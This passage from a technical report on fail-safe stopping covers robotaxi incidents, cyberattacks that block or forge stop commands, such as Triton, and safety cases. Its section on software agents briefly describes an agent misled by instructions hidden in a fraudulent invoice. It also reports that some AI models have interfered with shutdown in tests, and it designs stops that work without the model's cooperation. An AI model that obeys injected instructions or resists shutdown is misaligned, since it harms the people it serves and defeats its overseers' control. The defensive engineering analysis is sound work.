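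Smith's main argument is that if any stop the system can manage counts as success, then every system that can stop succeeds, however poor its design. A Level 3 car that halts in its lane when the driver does not respond would also qualify as Level 4, and the distinction between the levels would disappear. A fixed minimum standard would also prevent a developer from lowering its own requirements by leaving out a backup power supply.

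The proposal needs a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which Smith concedes is hard to draw. A brake actuator could belong to either. The boundary is even harder to draw when a manufacturer designs the whole vehicle around its automation. But manufacturers have to draw one anyway to analyse faults, and most cases that matter on the road are less ambiguous than the actuator.

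R185 requires manufacturers to report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, observed that this requirement does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. A car that stops on a level crossing with its parking brake on could therefore count as a success in the statistics unless there is a collision. This is a significant gap because the statistics are meant to reveal problems before a serious accident.

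A second SAE comment, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposed guidance that every vehicle leaving its design domain must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it relies on a fallback user. A few days later, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the drafting group dropped an explanation of how fallbacks might differ between vehicles that rely on a fallback user and those that don't, because it had not fully explored the matter. R185 separately forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which may prohibit some bad stops.

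Kröger and Brettin suggest ruling out, before the trip begins, any stretch of road where a car could not stop acceptably, even if it can handle the driving there. Applied strictly, this rule would close many bridges, tunnels and narrow streets to automated cars. The rule would be most reasonable on fast roads without a shoulder, where a stop in the lane is most dangerous.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

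The Cruise crash shows that leaving the lane can be worse than staying in it. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unoccupied car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards an empty crosswalk on the far side of the junction. Moments later, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), and its driver fled.

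The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, about 6.5 m ahead. Koopman reconstructed what followed from the reports Cruise commissioned.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the car's lane; braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
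| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The car restarted 0.05 s after stopping because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. To identify the type of collision, the software used its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. It had lost reliable track of the pedestrian when the Nissan hit her, and the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar. After a side impact, the software was programmed to move the car out of the traffic lane and reach a minimal risk condition there. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

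The manoeuvre might have continued for 100 feet. It ended early because the pedestrian's body made a wheel spin, which the software classified as a problem with the car's motion. One side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

The investigators found no failed hardware or software, so the crash involved the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the city had complained for months about robotaxis that blocked roads and emergency crews. The public version of the report does not confirm this.

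Remote staff in Arizona had live video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. If the car had waited just over three seconds after its first stop, the staff would have been watching before it moved again. Koopman concludes that a brief wait after a collision is justified, even under pressure to clear the road, and that a car should not move until the position of every person nearby is certain, including anyone beneath it.

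A rule about leaving a minimal risk condition would not necessarily have prevented the second movement, because the software was still treating the car as on its way to that condition.

Cruise made its position worse by not drawing attention to the dragging when it met regulators the next day, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Reporters saw a video that ended at the impact. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

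### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut off about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic signals dark across much of the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some blocked other robotaxis.

Waymo's cars could recognise a dark traffic signal and were programmed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the scene. In an explanation on 23 December, quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and that the outage had produced a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

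Such a backlog can build quickly. Waymo has not published its figures, but suppose that 20 employees each need 30 s per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If cars normally send 20 requests a minute, none waits long. If the blackout raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Five more employees would cut that wait to six minutes. If cars sent a third fewer requests during the blackout, the queue would not grow.

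Waiting cars can also generate more requests for help, because each one blocks a lane and some of the robotaxis behind it request help with the unusual obstruction. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and notes that staff may have to release particular cars first to clear a jam. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

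Smith also said that the outage might have brought down the mobile network, or that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff made. Waymo's statement supports the backlog as a cause but does not rule out these other explanations.

Asking for confirmation is a cautious rule for a single car at a single junction, but its weakness appeared when many junctions went dark at once. A company that staffs for the average number of requests assumes that they arrive more or less independently. The same assumption about faults fails when redundant computers share a power supply.

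Smith sees the event as support for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. If a car stops in a live lane where a human driver would not, and stays there until someone responds, Level 3 is arguably a more accurate label than Level 4.

### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

Wuhan is one of the main sites for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars there appear to have lost all contact with the company. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars standing in the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number of stopped cars as at least 100, while a July column on the Chinese news site iFeng puts it at 80 to 100.

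Some of the cars stopped on elevated ring roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger whose car stopped on one. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. According to reports that iFeng relayed, another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

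A third passenger had less trouble. In an account that FintecDaily repeats, the passenger waited ten minutes, pressed the button on the car's roof panel, reached an employee in well under a minute and walked away. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other drivers had run into some of the stationary cars.

The cause has not been officially confirmed. Police spoke of a suspected system failure, and staff told passengers there was a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The iFeng column states as fact that the cars lost their connection to the cloud, which triggered the minimal-risk routine. This is the most plausible account, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have published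 evidence for it.

Driverless vehicles are commonly designed to stop when they lose their link to the operator. German law requires such a vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if it loses the radio connection to its human supervisor. This makes sense for a single car, which would otherwise drive on with nobody able to help it or order it to stop. But the whole fleet shares this connection. If one car in a thousand loses its link in a given hour, an operator with a thousand cars has about one stranded car to collect. If the central computers fail, all the cars may stop within minutes, and there are far too few crews to recover them. Kröger and Brettin, who studied private cars, warn that even a road shoulder, one of the better places to stop, may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet.

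On 1 April Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended service throughout Wuhan. China also froze new robotaxi permits. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that the freeze had ended after several months. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reported that Momenta, a competitor of Baidu, then received a test licence in Shenzhen.

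Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August without an announcement. By 3 August, passengers could hail its cars in three districts away from the busy centre. Service was uneven, and FintecDaily reported that users in Caidian, one of the three, could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it.

On 2 April an official of the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of an investigation and the company's corrections. In early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Other operators with the same kind of dependence have therefore been able to learn little from the incident.

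### The Chinese standard

When the cars stopped in Wuhan, China was already drafting a mandatory standard for automated driving. According to the iFeng column, the version that the drafters completed on 16 June 2026 requires the on-board system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff.

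China's market regulator and its standards agency approved the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking.

The standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, according to the industry ministry's summary, which Legal Daily reprinted. The standard also specifies what must trigger the minimal-risk strategy and how the vehicle must carry it out. The summary does not mention lost communication, so it is unclear from the summary whether the June wording was kept unchanged.

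The clause's effect depends on what counts as "reasonable", since a car that loses its connection, brakes and stops in the middle of a ring road has also carried out a control strategy by itself. The clause would prevent another incident like the one in Wuhan only if inspectors interpret it to mean that a car with working sensors and steering should get out of the traffic first. They will be able to check this because, according to CCTV News, independent laboratories have to test each system in simulation, on a track and on the road. Switching off the radio link during a track test would show where the car stops, but not how a hundred cars behave when they all look for a place to park.

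China led the work on the UN's global technical regulation for automated driving, the companion to R185, which governments approved in June 2026. The ministry says its own standard is consistent with that text but more detailed, with a common set of test scenarios.

### Stopping early or driving on

Developers who favour stopping early can argue that software that has misjudged one thing may be misjudging others without detecting it, and that the car depends on this software for every further metre it drives. Stopping also gives a remote employee time to look at the situation. The Cruise car braked hard for an object that it could not reliably identify, and Koopman counts this among the things that went right. Across all three incidents, a robotaxi's fallback is known to have worsened only one serious injury, and it did so by moving the car again after it had stopped.

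That comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody was hurt in Wuhan, but cars did run into the stationary robotaxis, and a crash at higher speed could have killed a passenger. Reports of three incidents also provide little evidence about delays to ambulances, which crash records rarely include.

The case against stopping early grows with the size of the fleet. Gyllenhammar and colleagues, as Kröger and Brettin summarise their argument, hold that whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often cars make it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. Suppose a fleet makes *n* stops in a traffic lane each year, each lasting *t* hours, and that other vehicles hit a stationary car at a rate of *h* per hour. The expected number of collisions is

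*n* × *t* × *h*.

If 1,000 cars each stop once a month for ten minutes, the fleet spends 2,000 hours a year standing in traffic. If a stationary car is hit once in every 1,000 hours, that means two collisions a year. Stops that seem harmless when an engineer tests one car can therefore cause regular crashes across a fleet. By the same formula, clearing cars in five minutes prevents as many collisions as halving the number of stops. The formula leaves out the harm to people stuck behind the car, and it underestimates events like the one in Wuhan, where many stops happen together and each lasts longer.

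Operators have made opposite changes, which makes sense because their cars had failed in opposite ways. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like the one in October. Waymo decided that its cars had been too hesitant. It said it would send them information about power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out, and that it was revising confirmation rules that dated from its early, smaller service. This should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it relies more on the car's own decisions at junctions where human drivers also make mistakes.

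These changes suggest that what a car does next should depend on why it stopped. After a collision it should stay still, because someone may be underneath or beside it and its model of the scene is least reliable then. A car that loses its connection can usually still sense its surroundings and steer, so it should leave the traffic lane before it stops. Cases between these two are harder, such as a car on a motorway with a damaged sensor. Kröger and Brettin warn that the remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

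## Stopping a system that has been hacked or is acting abnormally

If a remote employee can stop a driverless car over a network, someone who breaks into that network may be able to stop it too. An intruder may also disable the equipment meant to stop a dangerous machine. Most of the methods described so far protect against faults, and the calculations behind them don't hold for attacks.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two independent stop channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 attempts to stop the robot. By chance, both would fail together about once in 100 million attempts. But an intruder with a stolen password that opens both channels can disable them, wait until a worker is in the aisle, and do the same to every robot of that model. The risk then depends on how likely an intruder is to gain access.

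### Blocked stops and forged stops

Attackers can block a stop command so that a dangerous machine keeps running, or forge one to halt a machine that was working properly.

Poland's railways have an emergency radio signal that halts trains remotely. Over a weekend in August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). On the following Tuesday, they stopped 25 more trains in four regions. Reuters (2023) reported that two men, one of them a serving police officer, were already under arrest over the earlier signals. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* notes that the signal was easy to imitate because trains could not check who had sent it.

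American trains have a similar weakness in the radio link that carries brake commands from the front of the train to the rear. Each message includes a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, so that the receiver can discard messages corrupted by interference. But anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum for a forged message. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, a 2025 warning from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The agency knew of no such attack, and an attacker would have to be within radio range.

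Sometimes an attacker can stop a system without sending it any command. Darroch (2026), in *Dutch railway network disrupted by “sabotage” to tracks*, reported that on 15 September 2026 railway workers in the Netherlands found objects that someone had put on the tracks. The objects had disrupted safety systems in 20 places, so trains could not run. CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026) later reported about 30 places. The objects also affected level crossings, according to Transport Online's *Mogelijke sabotage zorgt voor grote treinstoring in Noord- en Midden-Nederland* (2026). Gore-Langton (2026), in *Rail sabotage*, added that someone targeted some tracks again that evening after crews had cleared them. Better passwords would not have prevented the disruption, because whoever placed the objects imitated a danger instead of a command.

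A fail-safe system stops when it cannot confirm that continuing is safe, so anyone who can create that uncertainty can stop it. All fail-safe systems have this weakness to some degree. Designers usually accept it, but the risk grows when one person can stop hundreds of machines.

### One command for a whole fleet

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, including the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concludes in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could "in theory" stop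 the bus or make it unusable.

Fortune (2025) reported more bluntly that the test had shown Yutong could turn the buses off. Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied anyone could control them from China and said that software could not manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration. This denial does not fully address Ruter's finding, which concerned the power supply. Ruter is now adding a firewall that keeps control local, and a delay so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach a bus. Both are fairly easy to add because the bus has only one connection to the outside. Ruter expects this to become harder as later models integrate their systems more closely.

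The failure of a shared connection can stop a fleet without any attack, as the robotaxi outage in Wuhan probably showed. On 23 June 2026 the radio system that German railways depend on failed at 10:30 p.m., and every train in the country halted. Engineers fixed the problem in about 90 minutes, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026). ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled* (2026) attributed the failure to a component that workers had swapped during scheduled maintenance. An attacker who could disable the same component could also stop the trains, and could do so at rush hour.

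Operators can limit what one command can do. A company with 1,000 robotaxis might let an employee stop at most 20 cars a minute without a colleague's approval. A forged command would then need 50 minutes to stop the whole fleet, which would give staff time to notice. The limit would also delay a genuine stop, such as one ordered because the latest update makes cars ignore red lights, so a second person must always be available to approve a faster one. A stop command also does less harm if it makes each car leave traffic and park instead of cutting its power.

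### The Triton attack

The best-known attempt to block a safety shutdown took place in 2017 at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Like many such plants, it had a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers separate from the ones that run the process. These controllers shut the plant down when a quantity such as pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers used malware now known as Triton against the refinery's safety controllers, which were Schneider Electric's Triconex brand.

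The attackers had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). The refinery had not properly separated the office network from the safety system's network, and its controllers were open to reprogramming. *HatMan* (ICS-CERT, 2017), a US government analysis of the malware, explains that the protocol for programming the controllers required no proof of identity.

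Triton altered the controllers' firmware, the basic software that runs them, but changed only the working copy in memory and not the permanent copy. The altered firmware let the attackers read and change the controllers' memory and run their own code, which they could have used to prevent a shutdown. Disabling the shutdown would not by itself have damaged the refinery, because a safety controller doesn't intervene while the process runs normally. The danger was that a second attack or an ordinary fault could push the process outside its limits while the safety system was disabled.

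The refinery shut down because the malware had bugs. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, each controller has redundant processors, and the shutdown began when application code failed a validation check between them. The controllers treated the failed check as a fault and went to their safe state. An indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that this happened twice. It also alleges that the attackers included an employee of a Russian defence research institute and wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested these allegations.

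Redundancy helped here because it revealed a mismatch between the processors, but this was partly luck. Malware that altered every processor in the same way might have passed the check, just as a bug shared by three copies of one program can. ICS-CERT warned that the attackers might already have a corrected version of the malware. The same group also broke into a second facility, according to Miller, Brubaker and colleagues in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*.

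The refinery's response shows how easily people can mistake an attack for a fault. Its safety-system support staff did not at first suspect an attack, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. After the August incident, the attackers regained access to a file server to find out how the refinery had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

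### Protecting the stop function

The most important defence is a stop path that does not pass through the main computer. If the warehouse robot's emergency button opens a relay in the motor's power supply, an intruder who controls the navigation software cannot keep the motor running. The FBI recommends that safety systems have their own isolated network. If other computers need data from the safety system, the FBI suggests a one-way gateway, which only lets data out.

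Commands sent by radio or over a network need authentication. The control room calculates a code from the message and a secret key, and attaches it to the message. The robot repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the codes differ. Each message also needs a number that never repeats, or an intruder could record a genuine stop command and replay it the next day. However, a robot whose key has expired would reject a genuine stop command. Designers therefore usually require no authentication for the stop button on the machine itself, since whoever presses it has to be standing there.

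A code cannot prevent an intruder from blocking the stop command. One remedy is to let the robot move only while it keeps receiving valid permission. If permission arrives ten times a second and the robot brakes after missing five messages in a row, it starts braking within half a second of the link being blocked. At 2 m/s, it travels up to one metre before braking begins. This design also allows anyone who can jam the radio to stop the robot.

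Hardware interlocks limit what software can do. A Triconex controller has a key switch, and nobody can reprogram the controller unless the switch is set to "PROGRAM". Operators often need to change settings and may leave the switch there, so the FBI recommends an alarm that shows when it is in that position. The switch must also be in the right position before an attack, because once the Triton malware was in the controller's memory, it accepted the attackers' commands regardless of the key's position. Jeffries and colleagues recommend including some protection that uses no software, such as a pressure relief valve.

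Verified start-up, often called secure boot, prevents a machine from starting with altered software. A small program in permanent memory checks the digital signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. Secure boot would not have detected Triton while the controller was running, because the permanent copy of the controller's software was intact. Restarting would have removed the malware, but an attacker still on the network could have installed it again. The machine therefore also has to check its software during operation.

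A machine that loses contact needs a default response that it can carry out with its own sensors, because someone who jams the link can choose where and when that response begins. A drone that always lands on the spot when it loses its signal is easy to steal. Flying home makes theft harder, but it relies on satellite navigation signals, which an attacker can also fake.

Restarting after an attack takes more care than restarting after a fault. Investigators need the contents of the computer's memory, which disappear when the power goes off, so an emergency stop that simply cuts all power may destroy evidence. A better design cuts power to the motors and disconnects the network but leaves the computer running until someone has copied its memory. Staff can then reinstall the software from a trusted copy, change the keys and passwords, and have a named person authorise the restart. They should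 keep their plans for these steps on a separate network, since the Triton attackers looked for that kind of information.

### Failing safe and failing secure

Safety and security can require opposite responses to the same event. When the power fails, a fail-safe electric lock opens so that people can escape from a fire, while a fail-secure lock stays shut so that a thief cannot get in by cutting the power. Many buildings meet both needs with a door that stays locked from the outside but has a mechanical handle on the inside. A robotaxi can use the same arrangement to let passengers out after a power failure without letting strangers in.

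Other conflicts between security and safety are harder to prevent through design. Suppose a car's brake controller starts receiving commands with invalid authentication codes. Under a strict security rule, the controller would ignore them, but the cause may be a corrupted key rather than an intruder, and then the car would lose its brakes. In a car with a driver, a hydraulic connection to the pedal lets the driver brake anyway. A driverless car needs a second controller, with its own key, that can at least bring it to a stop.

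Anti-theft immobilisers can also bring security into conflict with safety. Preventing a parked car from starting is fairly harmless even if someone triggers the device by mistake, but cutting the engine on a motorway could kill people, so immobilisers are usually designed to act only when the car is stationary. In general, designers should prioritise safety wherever the secure response could injure someone within seconds, and then limit what an attacker can gain from that choice.

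### What the standards require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a kind of vehicle. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its management system. This has to cover development, production and the period afterwards until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. For each type, the manufacturer then has to:

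- assess the risks, including a list of threats in an annex, such as forged messages, attacks on the company's servers and manipulation of remote immobilisers;
- protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protection before approval;
- detect and prevent attacks, and record enough data for investigators to analyse them;
- report to the authority at least once a year.

The authority itself tests a sample of the measures and can withdraw an approval. But the regulation does not specify what a moving car should do when it detects an attack. The manufacturer has to work out a safe response under other rules, such as those on minimal risk conditions, which mostly address faults. A security flaw can also count as a defect if someone is hurt.

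Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, to meet the regulation. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, considers the standard a close match for the regulation. The standard covers governance, risk management, suppliers, monitoring and incident response, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from VicOne, which sells car security products. Like ISO 26262, which deals with faults, it prescribes a process but no particular technology.

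IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant's network into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the controlled connections between them). After Triton, Schneider Electric advised its customers to isolate their safety systems in this way. The series also defines four security levels, each meant to withstand a more skilled and better funded attacker than the last. Unlike the integrity levels of IEC 61508, these levels do not correspond to failure rates, because nobody can calculate how often a plant will be attacked.

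The cause of abnormal behaviour is not always known. The refinery's engineers saw their controllers fail repeatedly long before they knew an attack was the reason, and a learned system may behave oddly with no fault or intruder. P7009.1, the companion project to IEEE 7009, deals with interventions in such cases. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the project was approved in November 2024 and is still under way. It will define capabilities that an operator needs to manage the safety of a system in use. The published scope does not list the interventions or specify who should decide on them, which is the harder question when stopping is risky and the cause is unclear.

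### Stopping a software agent

A software agent built on an AI model can send email, change databases or spend money through other companies' computers. Ending the running program prevents the agent from making new decisions, but the effects of earlier ones may continue because it has no single power supply to cut.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. At 10:00 an employee notices that it is sending money to the wrong accounts and ends the process. The agent may have followed instructions hidden in a fraudulent invoice.

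| What may still be active | What could happen next | What a safe stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as a key to the bank's payment service | A copy of the agent, or a thief, keeps paying | Revoke them at the bank, not only on the agent's computer |
| Queued jobs | Forty payments go out at noon | Freeze the queue and review each one |
| Copies, helper agents and automatic restarts | Another server resumes the work | Stop everything running under the agent's identity and block new starts |
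| Half-finished changes | The bank has paid an invoice that the accounts still show as unpaid, so someone pays it again | Complete or reverse each change |

Staff should revoke the agent's access before they look for the jobs it has already started, because an agent that still has access can start new ones during the search. Revoking access in the middle of a task may leave data inconsistent, so the staff who repair the records need a separate account that the agent has never used.

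Revocation may also take time, because some services accept a digital pass until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If a pass lasts an hour and the agent makes two payments a minute, it could make up to 120 more payments after someone cancels the pass. A five-minute pass lowers that limit to ten, but the agent then has to renew its pass twelve times an hour. If the server that issues passes fails, every agent in the company stops within five minutes. A shared radio link creates the same weakness for a fleet of vehicles.

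Data is easiest to keep consistent inside one database, which can group several changes into a transaction so that either all of them take effect or none do. No such transaction covers both the bank and the company's accounts. The agent therefore needs to record each action before taking it, and to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject duplicates. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. Delaying these by ten minutes gives a person time to cancel them.

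In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A stop should therefore work without the model's cooperation, just as the robot's relay works without its navigation software. The agent should not have permission to change the stop control, the log or its own access rights. The EU's AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems, but a button that only ends the process would not affect anything listed in the table.

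Stopping an agent can also do harm. When an agent that orders medicines for a hospital is shut down, the orders stop, even if the shutdown is clean and the records are consistent. A person or a simpler program has to take over within hours. Before restarting the agent, staff should save its instructions, its log and the data it read, and issue new credentials. They can then let it propose orders for a while without the authority to place them.

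## How a safety case argues that a system fails safely

Run-time monitors, backup batteries and remote staff each deal with part of what can go wrong. Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developer has to convince someone, such as a regulator, an insurer or its own board, that these measures together are enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Some laws require developers to submit one.

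A developer who follows a prescriptive standard also produces many documents, but why those documents show that the product is safe stays implicit, according to Adler and Klaes (2022) in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. This causes problems when a product no longer fits the assumptions behind the standard, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple and always react in the same way. A safety case writes the reasoning down so that others can challenge it.

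### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result, and the argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Koopman (2021) gives an example that begins with the claim "System avoids pedestrians". The argument is that the car detects people and steers around them. This leads to three narrower claims that engineers can test separately: the car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre.

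Most arguments also depend on assumptions. Adler and Klaes mention an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if their clothing lets enough heat through. The factory may therefore have to restrict what people wear near the robot. If nobody writes the assumption down, a manager could buy warmer jackets without knowing that they make the robot dangerous.

According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the nuclear industry began to write safety cases in the 1950s, but the theory behind the current form dates from the 1990s. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday reasoning. Their research produced two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims Argument Evidence, which both show the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top.

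In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram explains how the author splits a claim into smaller ones, and a circle at the bottom of a branch refers to evidence. Ovals contain assumptions, and rounded boxes contain context, such as the roads on which the car may drive. A diamond under a claim means that nobody has supported it yet, so a reviewer can find the gaps without reading hundreds of pages.

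### An argument for a safe stop

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis in a city and wants to support the claim "after any single fault the vehicle reaches an acceptable stop". It first has to define the terms of that claim. The taxis use roads with a limit of 50 km/h and do not operate in snow. A stop is acceptable if the car comes to rest outside moving traffic within 60 seconds of the fault and a person takes charge of it within another minute. The company also allows up to one stop in twenty to end in a traffic lane, with the hazard lights on.

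The argument follows the car from the fault to the end of the stop. All figures are invented.

| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects any fault that prevents normal driving | A monitor covers every component in the fault analysis | 6,000 injected faults |
| It can still steer and brake for 60 seconds | The backup supply and second brake circuit share no parts with the main ones | Analysis of common causes, battery and brake tests |
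| It reaches a suitable place to stop | The planned routes have enough places to pull over | A survey of the routes and 400 stops on public roads |
| A person takes charge within a minute | The control room has enough staff | A year of call records |

To support the first claim, engineers use fault injection: they deliberately cause faults by cutting cables, freezing sensor readings and corrupting values in memory. The monitors catch all 6,000 faults in time. The statistics used for failure-free test hours also apply here, and give 95% confidence that the monitors miss less than 3/6,000, or 0.05%, of such faults. This result covers only faults like those injected, and the engineers could not inject a kind of fault they had not thought of.

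The claim about power and braking rests mostly on analysis. The steering, brakes, sensors and computers together draw 1 kW during the fallback, so a minute of driving uses about 17 watt-hours. An aged backup battery still delivers 25 watt-hours at −10 °C, which leaves some reserve. The second brake circuit slows the car at 4 m/s², enough to stop from 50 km/h in 24 m. Engineers also have to check that one event, such as water in a connector, cannot disable both the main and backup power supplies.

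After a fault, the car slows to 25 km/h, at which it covers about 420 m in a minute. In the survey, 9,700 of 10,000 points on the road network had a place to pull over within that distance. The other 300 points are on two bridges and in a tunnel, so the company removes the bridges and the tunnel from its routes. In 12 of the 400 stops on public roads, the car ended up in a traffic lane because the spaces were occupied. That is 3%, and the sample is large enough to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the permitted 5%.

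Each taxi needs help about once a month, so the control room receives roughly 33 calls a day. Its records show that staff answered 99% of them within a minute. A regulator would probably want more than this. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that six British regulatory and assurance bodies expect an assurance case for a robot to include, among other things, fallback modes as well as normal operation, explicit assumptions, independence between the AI and the safety systems, and guarantees that operators can intervene when needed. The call records show only that staff answered, so the company also needs trials in which staff resolve the situation.

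The main claim covers only faults, so it would not apply to a crash like the one involving Cruise, in which no hardware or software had failed.

### A doubt that breaks the argument

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for defeaters, as well as for safety monitors and learned sensors, so that the case includes known problems with autonomy. The researchers also held workshops where British defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

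A reviewer of the taxi company's case might ask what happens if the mobile network fails for the whole fleet. This is a single fault, so the main claim covers it. Each car detects the loss of its connection and still has power and brakes, so the first two claims hold. But the staff cannot take charge of any car, because they would need the failed network to do so.

The claim about stopping places also fails, because the survey counted a space as available if one car could use it, and now 1,000 cars need spaces at the same time. If the company has 20 recovery crews and each can clear three cars an hour, the last car waits almost 17 hours. The mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan suggests that such an event could realistically happen.

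The evidence was all correct, but the survey, the road tests and the call records covered only cars that stopped one at a time. The argument relied on the unstated assumption that this would continue. More test stops of the same kind would have made the company more confident without exposing the mistake.

Several repairs are possible, but each needs its own argument. A second network helps only if it shares no masts or power supply with the first, and it does not help if the company's own servers have failed. The cars could instead drive to assigned parking places without a connection. That removes the need for immediate human help but weakens any argument elsewhere in the safety case that staff can stop a car whose software malfunctions. Limiting how long the cars can drive without a connection would be a compromise. The company could then disconnect 50 cars at once in a trial, simulate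 the other 950, and rewrite the main claim to cover the fleet.

It could also restrict the claim to faults inside one car. The argument would then be valid again, and the regulator could see that it does not cover a network failure.

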